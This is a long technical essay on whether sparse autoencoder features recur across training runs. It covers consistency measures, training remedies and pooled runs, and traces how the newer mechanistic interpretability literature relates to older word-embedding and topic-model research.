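Both dictionaries rebuild all four vectors exactly, using at most two active directions, no negative weights and a total weight of 5. The directions b and c have a cosine of only 0.5, so the runs would count as sharing two of their three features under the usual threshold of 0.7. More data of this kind would not help choose between the dictionaries, because each can rebuild any vector whose second number is not negative.

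Allowing negative weights can restore uniqueness. The vector d can then be written as −1 times a, so the dictionary a, b, c needs only one direction per vector. By the argument for k = 1, no other dictionary of its size can do this.

Two runs can also learn the same dictionary but produce different codes. With all four directions in the dictionary, the vector (0, 1) equals both 1.15c + 0.58a and 1.15b + 0.58d, two codes with no direction in common. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also by placing two pairs of directions in one plane. Comparing dictionaries is therefore not enough to show that two autoencoders would describe a text the same way.

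### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the stability of each latent separately. They chose one of their 96 autoencoders as an anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 has an estimated probability of 0.80 of reappearing in a new run. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 5 percentage points.

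Removing stable latents, those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones. It also did more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the rebuilt activations back into the model. The stable latents were active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones, but the four-to-one ratio more than makes up for this difference.

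The unstable latents still share some structure across runs. In the example above, neither b nor c appears in both dictionaries, but both lie in the same plane. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the axes that best account for the unstable directions of one run account for those of other runs almost as well. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their directions also worked about equally well on another.

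The shared region is large, however. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions occupy about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A reader can know that a region of more than 450 dimensions recurs without knowing which concepts it contains.

A test on synthetic data shows how such a pattern can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues made data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The autoencoders could recover the plane but not the individual features in it, even though those features were real. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a language model has the same cause.

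### A standard measure of consistency

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Without agreement, the paper says, researchers have to interpret every new autoencoder from scratch and can't replicate findings about particular latents. It proposes measuring agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which pairs the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs.

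The average similarity between two runs' features can be higher than the share of features they have in common. If three pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, the PW-MCC is their average, 0.83, even if a stricter rule that also compares encoder vectors accepts only two of the pairs. Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, after choosing the settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower share of common features in the same model, but the two results are compatible because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule and a dictionary twice as large.

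The cosine between paired latents reflects similarity in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Agreement was also higher for latents that were active more often, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most active and 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times per million tokens.

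Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder were hardly ever active, which lowered its average. A single measure helps, but results still depend on how researchers train the autoencoders and which latents they count.

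### Changing the training

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the autoencoder's squared weights. In the TopK experiments the decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty effectively acted on the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most latents died in the process. With 40 active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small autoencoder without the penalty to test this. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues had found far more overlap in the same language model without such a penalty.

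The penalty also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which the researchers obtained no valid explanation. Counting all of those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

Nelson and colleagues tried to remove three obstacles to a unique answer. They call the result an identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE).

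- Ordinary autoencoders need separate latents for opposite directions, like a and d in the example. AbsTopK keeps the k largest values regardless of sign, so one latent can cover both.
- Latents that are active together may have overlapping directions. An extra penalty pushes the directions of such latents towards right angles.
- A one-pass encoder may fail to find the best code. The multistep version, iSAE-ME, refines the code five times.

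They prove that two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct well, the latents they use together overlap little, and the codes are varied enough. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it.

The table shows results for artificial data and for Pythia-160M. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Similarity is the average cosine of matched directions.

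| | artificial: error | code overlap | similarity | Pythia: error | code overlap | similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

On the artificial data, the full method is almost perfect. Part of the gain over TopK is unsurprising, because the true codes include negative weights, which TopK cannot produce. On Pythia, no version improves both reconstruction and the agreement between dictionaries. AbsTopK by itself is the most stable. Its code overlap implies that, with 40 latents active at a time, two runs typically agree on about 31, compared with 23 for TopK. The multistep encoder reconstructs best but makes the runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation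 is the main remaining obstacle.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar trade-off on GPT-2. In an autoencoder trained to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity, 2.8% of the latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but its explained variance was lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892.

### Pooling many runs

Icasso deals with unstable components by running ICA many times and keeping the components that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did much the same with autoencoders. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They then trained the resulting autoencoder briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

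It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so pooling avoided most of the loss in reconstruction that came with the other remedies. It also contained far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, it did slightly better in probing with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and in automated interpretability (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests that remove latents. However, pooling favours whatever most runs find, so it may discard rare concepts that are real but hard to learn.

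The main drawback of using multiple runs is the computation required. Each source autoencoder used 1 billion tokens, so ten runs take 10 billion and all 96 take 96 billion, though a modest number gave most of the benefit. This is practical for small language models. Nelson and colleagues needed about four hours for one TopK run on 512 million tokens, so ten such runs would take about 40 hours. Ten independent versions of a collection like Gemma Scope, however, would take more than twice the computation used to train GPT-3, although runs on the same text could reduce this by sharing the language model's activations.

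### Are there true features to find?

Because runs disagree, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that suitable methods can produce high agreement, and that even a pragmatic description is more useful to science if its parts are stable.

Their experiments on artificial data show that runs can disagree even when true features exist, so instability alone cannot settle the question. When they trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data made from 80 features, the dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with an average of only 0.77. The spare latents let different runs represent the same features in different ways. With 80 latents for 800 features, both figures were lower (0.75 and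 0.60) because no run had room for all the features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the strongest case for true features. It assumes that a language model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features. If the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many features for at least one input. For example, a dictionary might save space with one entry for "tree beside a pavement", but a tree in a field would then be harder to describe. The theory also predicts that larger autoencoders, with a suitable level of sparsity, recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

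The researchers tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas PCA mostly shared none and never more than 15%. In some cases, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, which is hard to explain if larger dictionaries only divide concepts more finely.

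These results are evidence that different autoencoders find a common core of features. They are weaker evidence about the 30% that did not persist, and even the common features might reflect recurring patterns in text that any sparse method would find, whether or not the language model uses them. Better training may recover some of the unstable features, but longer training alone probably won't, since the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 levelled off above zero. Where the model uses a plane or a curve, that structure may be real even if no set of single directions is the correct one. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in general terms and proves that some groups of hidden variables can be separated from others even when the individual variables cannot be recovered.

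### Why agreement is not proof

Runs can agree because they share initial values. Archetypal autoencoders, which tie their directions to examples from the training data, seemed more stable than ordinary ones, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes that gain to shared initial values.

Runs can also agree because the method has the same bias every time. Suppose b in the earlier example is a true feature and c is just the sum of b and d. An L1 penalty would favour a third dictionary over both of the earlier ones. Of all the dictionaries that keep a and d and rebuild the four vectors exactly, the one with (0, 1) as its third direction has the smallest total weight, 4.73 instead of 5. Every run that found this optimum would return (0, 1), which is not a true feature. LSA is an older example, since its first dimension in the toy table would mix money with water on every run.

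In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". Their comparison with a random GPT-2, whose latents rarely reappeared, supports its use as a null check. The evidence for using it as a filter is weaker. When they trained their pooled autoencoder further, some of its latents moved towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help to rebuild the activations. A filter that discards every unstable latent could therefore remove real information, and it could also keep stable latents that reflect an error shared across runs.

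## How much of the earlier work reached mechanistic interpretability?

Research on sparse coding of word embeddings reached mechanistic interpretability early, and two of the papers that launched sparse autoencoders credit it. Older research on human evaluation, independent components and repeated runs appears far less in those papers. A few people worked in both fields, but the wider research communities formed separately. In 2023, members of the older community began to accuse the newer one of reinventing its work.

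### What the early papers cited

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cited none of the eight older works in the table below. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues named three of them, and so did *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The first column shows what Templeton cited in *Word Equations* (2020), a paper from the older field. The Bricken column covers only the paper's discussion of related work, while the other columns cover full reference lists.

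| older work | Templeton | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | no | method only | no | no |
| word intrusion (Chang and colleagues) | yes | not named | no | no |
| *WordICA* | no | not named | no | no |
| *Icasso* | no | not named | no | no |
| NNSE | no | not named | no | no |
| sparse coding (Faruqui and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes |
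| atoms of discourse (Arora and colleagues) | no | yes | no | yes |
| *SPINE* | yes | yes | no | yes |

"Method only" means that Bricken and colleagues mention LDA as the technique behind Word2Sense, another set of sparse word embeddings, but don't discuss topic models themselves.

The newer papers credit three works, all of which rewrite already trained word vectors as sparse sums. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also credits the older field with part of the theory, tracing the modern idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues and to a 2016 essay by Gabriel Goh. It adds that many early papers "prefigured modern thinking on superposition" in different terms.

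Cunningham and colleagues took sparse coding from neuroscience instead. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. They treated neurons as the sparse components that explained the data, whereas a sparse autoencoder treats a network's neurons as the data to explain.

Researchers may know a method without citing work on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite no work on ICA, but they used it as a baseline, and it did best of the four alternatives they tried. In one layer, its components scored about as well as their latents. They attributed this to ICA's search for non-Gaussian directions, and found that latents with higher kurtosis tended to have slightly better interpretability scores (correlations between 0.15 and 0.24). So they knew the principle, whether or not they had read about ICA's use on word embeddings.

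Bricken and colleagues checked whether latents recur across their two transformers, but did not discuss *Icasso*. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The first column of the table is a useful control. Templeton's *Word Equations* leaves out five of the eight works, including NNSE, whose objective is nearly the same as its own. Researchers who worked on interpretable word embeddings were already overlooking some of this literature, so its absence from later papers is weak evidence of a gap between communities.

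A citation also doesn't show that anyone applied a lesson. Subramanian and colleagues had tested *SPINE* by word intrusion. Bricken and colleagues cite *SPINE*, but one of them rated the latents on a 14-point scale instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites it too, but used the language model Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well a description fitted the text that activated a latent. There may have been good reasons not to use word intrusion. The 14-point scale includes points for whether a latent's effect on the next token makes sense, which a list of top words cannot show.

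### People who worked on both sides

Adly Templeton of Anthropic is the lead author on *Scaling Monosemanticity*. An Adly Templeton also wrote *Word Equations*, which is based on an undergraduate thesis at Williams College. Neither paper links the two, but they are very probably the same person, because the name is unusual and the method is the same. The reading also matches, since Bricken and colleagues, including the Anthropic Templeton, name five early works on word embeddings, four of which *Word Equations* had cited. *Word Equations* also ends with a wish to learn how such methods apply to deep learning models.

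In *Word Equations*, Templeton used the older field's main test, asking crowd workers to spot an intruder among four top words for each dimension. They found it 31% of the time with the original dense vectors, 77% with the method of Faruqui and colleagues, and 80% with dimensions labelled by real words, rising to 84% when they saw the label as a hint. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites neither *Word Equations* nor the paper that introduced the test. If the Templeton who wrote *Word Equations* is also the one at the centre of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, this would be a clear case of an author leaving out work they knew well.

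Olshausen is a better documented link. He and Yubei Chen co-wrote a 2019 paper that applied dictionary learning to word embeddings, and then the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues that applied it to BERT. Bricken and colleagues thank Olshausen for detailed comments on their draft.

Trenton Bricken also came to the subject from neuroscience. According to his MATS profile, *Trenton Bricken*, he was a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, which Olshausen has long directed. His doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), treats sparsity as something brains and artificial intelligence share. These personal links all lead back to sparse coding, which is also the part of the older work that the newer papers cite.

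### How two communities formed

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain the wider separation as a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published analyses of neural language models since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, their field's main conference, gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work in computer vision from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier and had come under growing criticism. Olah and his colleagues wanted to work out how a network computes its answer, which was a new approach in vision. When they turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others had pursued similar goals for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the group's methods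 there "represented a direct continuation" of existing work.

Different publishing and reading habits kept the groups apart. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity and that understanding it would reduce the danger. MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, became an important way into the field. Until the middle of 2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some even opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers who followed journals and conferences often didn't know this work existed. New entrants, in turn, learned from popular guides whose reading lists on language models began with work from 2021 or 2022.

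As a result, the word "mechanistic" acquired several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research on a network's internals;
- any research by members of the new community;
- all interpretability research.

In the third sense, the label depends more on who wrote a paper than on what is in it. For example, NLP researchers had published on sparse coding for years before it became a leading method of mechanistic interpretability.

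### The charge of reinvention

The dispute became public once the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to find out what information they contain.

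Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a case of misplaced credit. Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see how the output changes. A widely read guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues, however, credit one of the 2020 papers when they use the technique.

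These complaints are limited evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and document the clash largely through social media posts. Belinkov was criticising a paper about reading and controlling a model's representations, and Andreas was writing about probing, so neither complaint shows that the researchers behind sparse autoencoders ignored word embeddings. The citations show that two of the three early papers did not ignore them.

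Nanda accepted part of the criticism at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, where he conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to the NLP venues devoted to the same questions. One deterrent was an ACL policy on preprints, which the association has since changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and note that many NLP researchers now call their own work "mechanistic".

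Stephen Casper of MIT made a related charge in 2023, that the new field was renaming known problems. Superposition is an obvious candidate, because machine learning researchers had long studied disentanglement, the attempt to give each independent factor in the data its own dimension. Bricken and colleagues regard the two as different problems, because research on disentanglement usually assumes that there are no more factors than dimensions, whereas superposition means that there are more. Giving every concept its own dimension would then force a network to discard many concepts, which would hurt its performance.

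This answers the charge on disentanglement, but it doesn't distinguish superposition from the work on word embeddings. Arora and colleagues' dictionary already had far more directions than their word vectors had dimensions, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges this precedent.

Despite the disagreement, Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and Joshua Batson of Anthropic.

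### Did new aims justify a new start?

The best argument for starting afresh is that language models posed a problem that word embeddings did not. Murphy and colleagues could build interpretable dimensions into NNSE because they set out to make an embedding and could choose its objective. A language model is trained to predict text, and that training can favour neurons that mix features even when there is no superposition.

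Bricken and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. Suppose the neuron is on only for the first feature. The network then predicts the right token a quarter of the time, and otherwise has to divide its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is

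¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for the first two features, the network always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes two features. The researchers also trained language models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, but these neurons still responded to unrelated things. They concluded that changing the architecture would not be enough.

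This is a strong reason to extract features after training instead of building them in. But Faruqui and colleagues had already done that with finished embeddings in 2015, so the argument justifies a new application more than a new method. The researchers had also tried the classic methods first, so they did not start from nothing.

The aims were also more ambitious. Cunningham and colleagues describe the dream of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would help guarantee that it does not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. Nobody had sought such a guarantee from word embeddings, and older tests such as word intrusion cannot provide one. But the aim makes the older question of stability more pressing, because a list of features that changes with the random seed is a poor basis for a guarantee.

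### The older fields forgot things too

Researchers in the older fields did not always apply their own lessons. Word intrusion dates from 2009, but the two surveys of neural topic models mentioned earlier found that later papers neglected human evaluation and stability across runs. These models came from the same field as the work of Chang and colleagues, so separation between research communities cannot explain the neglect.

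Something similar happened in probing research. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that early studies often lacked proper baselines, and that many methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. NLP researchers responded with control tasks and stricter probes.

Bricken and colleagues included a random transformer as a baseline. Human raters scored the trained network's latents higher, but the random network had a higher median automated score, and more of its latents responded to a single token. This result appeared in an appendix, more than a year before Heap et al. published a paper on the same weakness in automated scoring.

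### A return to older methods

In 2025 and 2026, several groups took up older methods directly. Liu and Han applied ICA to language models, Girrbach and Akata derived the autoencoder's loss from a relative of LDA, and Zheng and colleagues fitted LDA to counts of active latents. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a correlated topic model for comparison, and Heap et al. tested sparse autoencoders on GloVe vectors. Paulo and Belrose adapted the intrusion test to latents, and of these projects, theirs came closest to the human evaluations of 2009.
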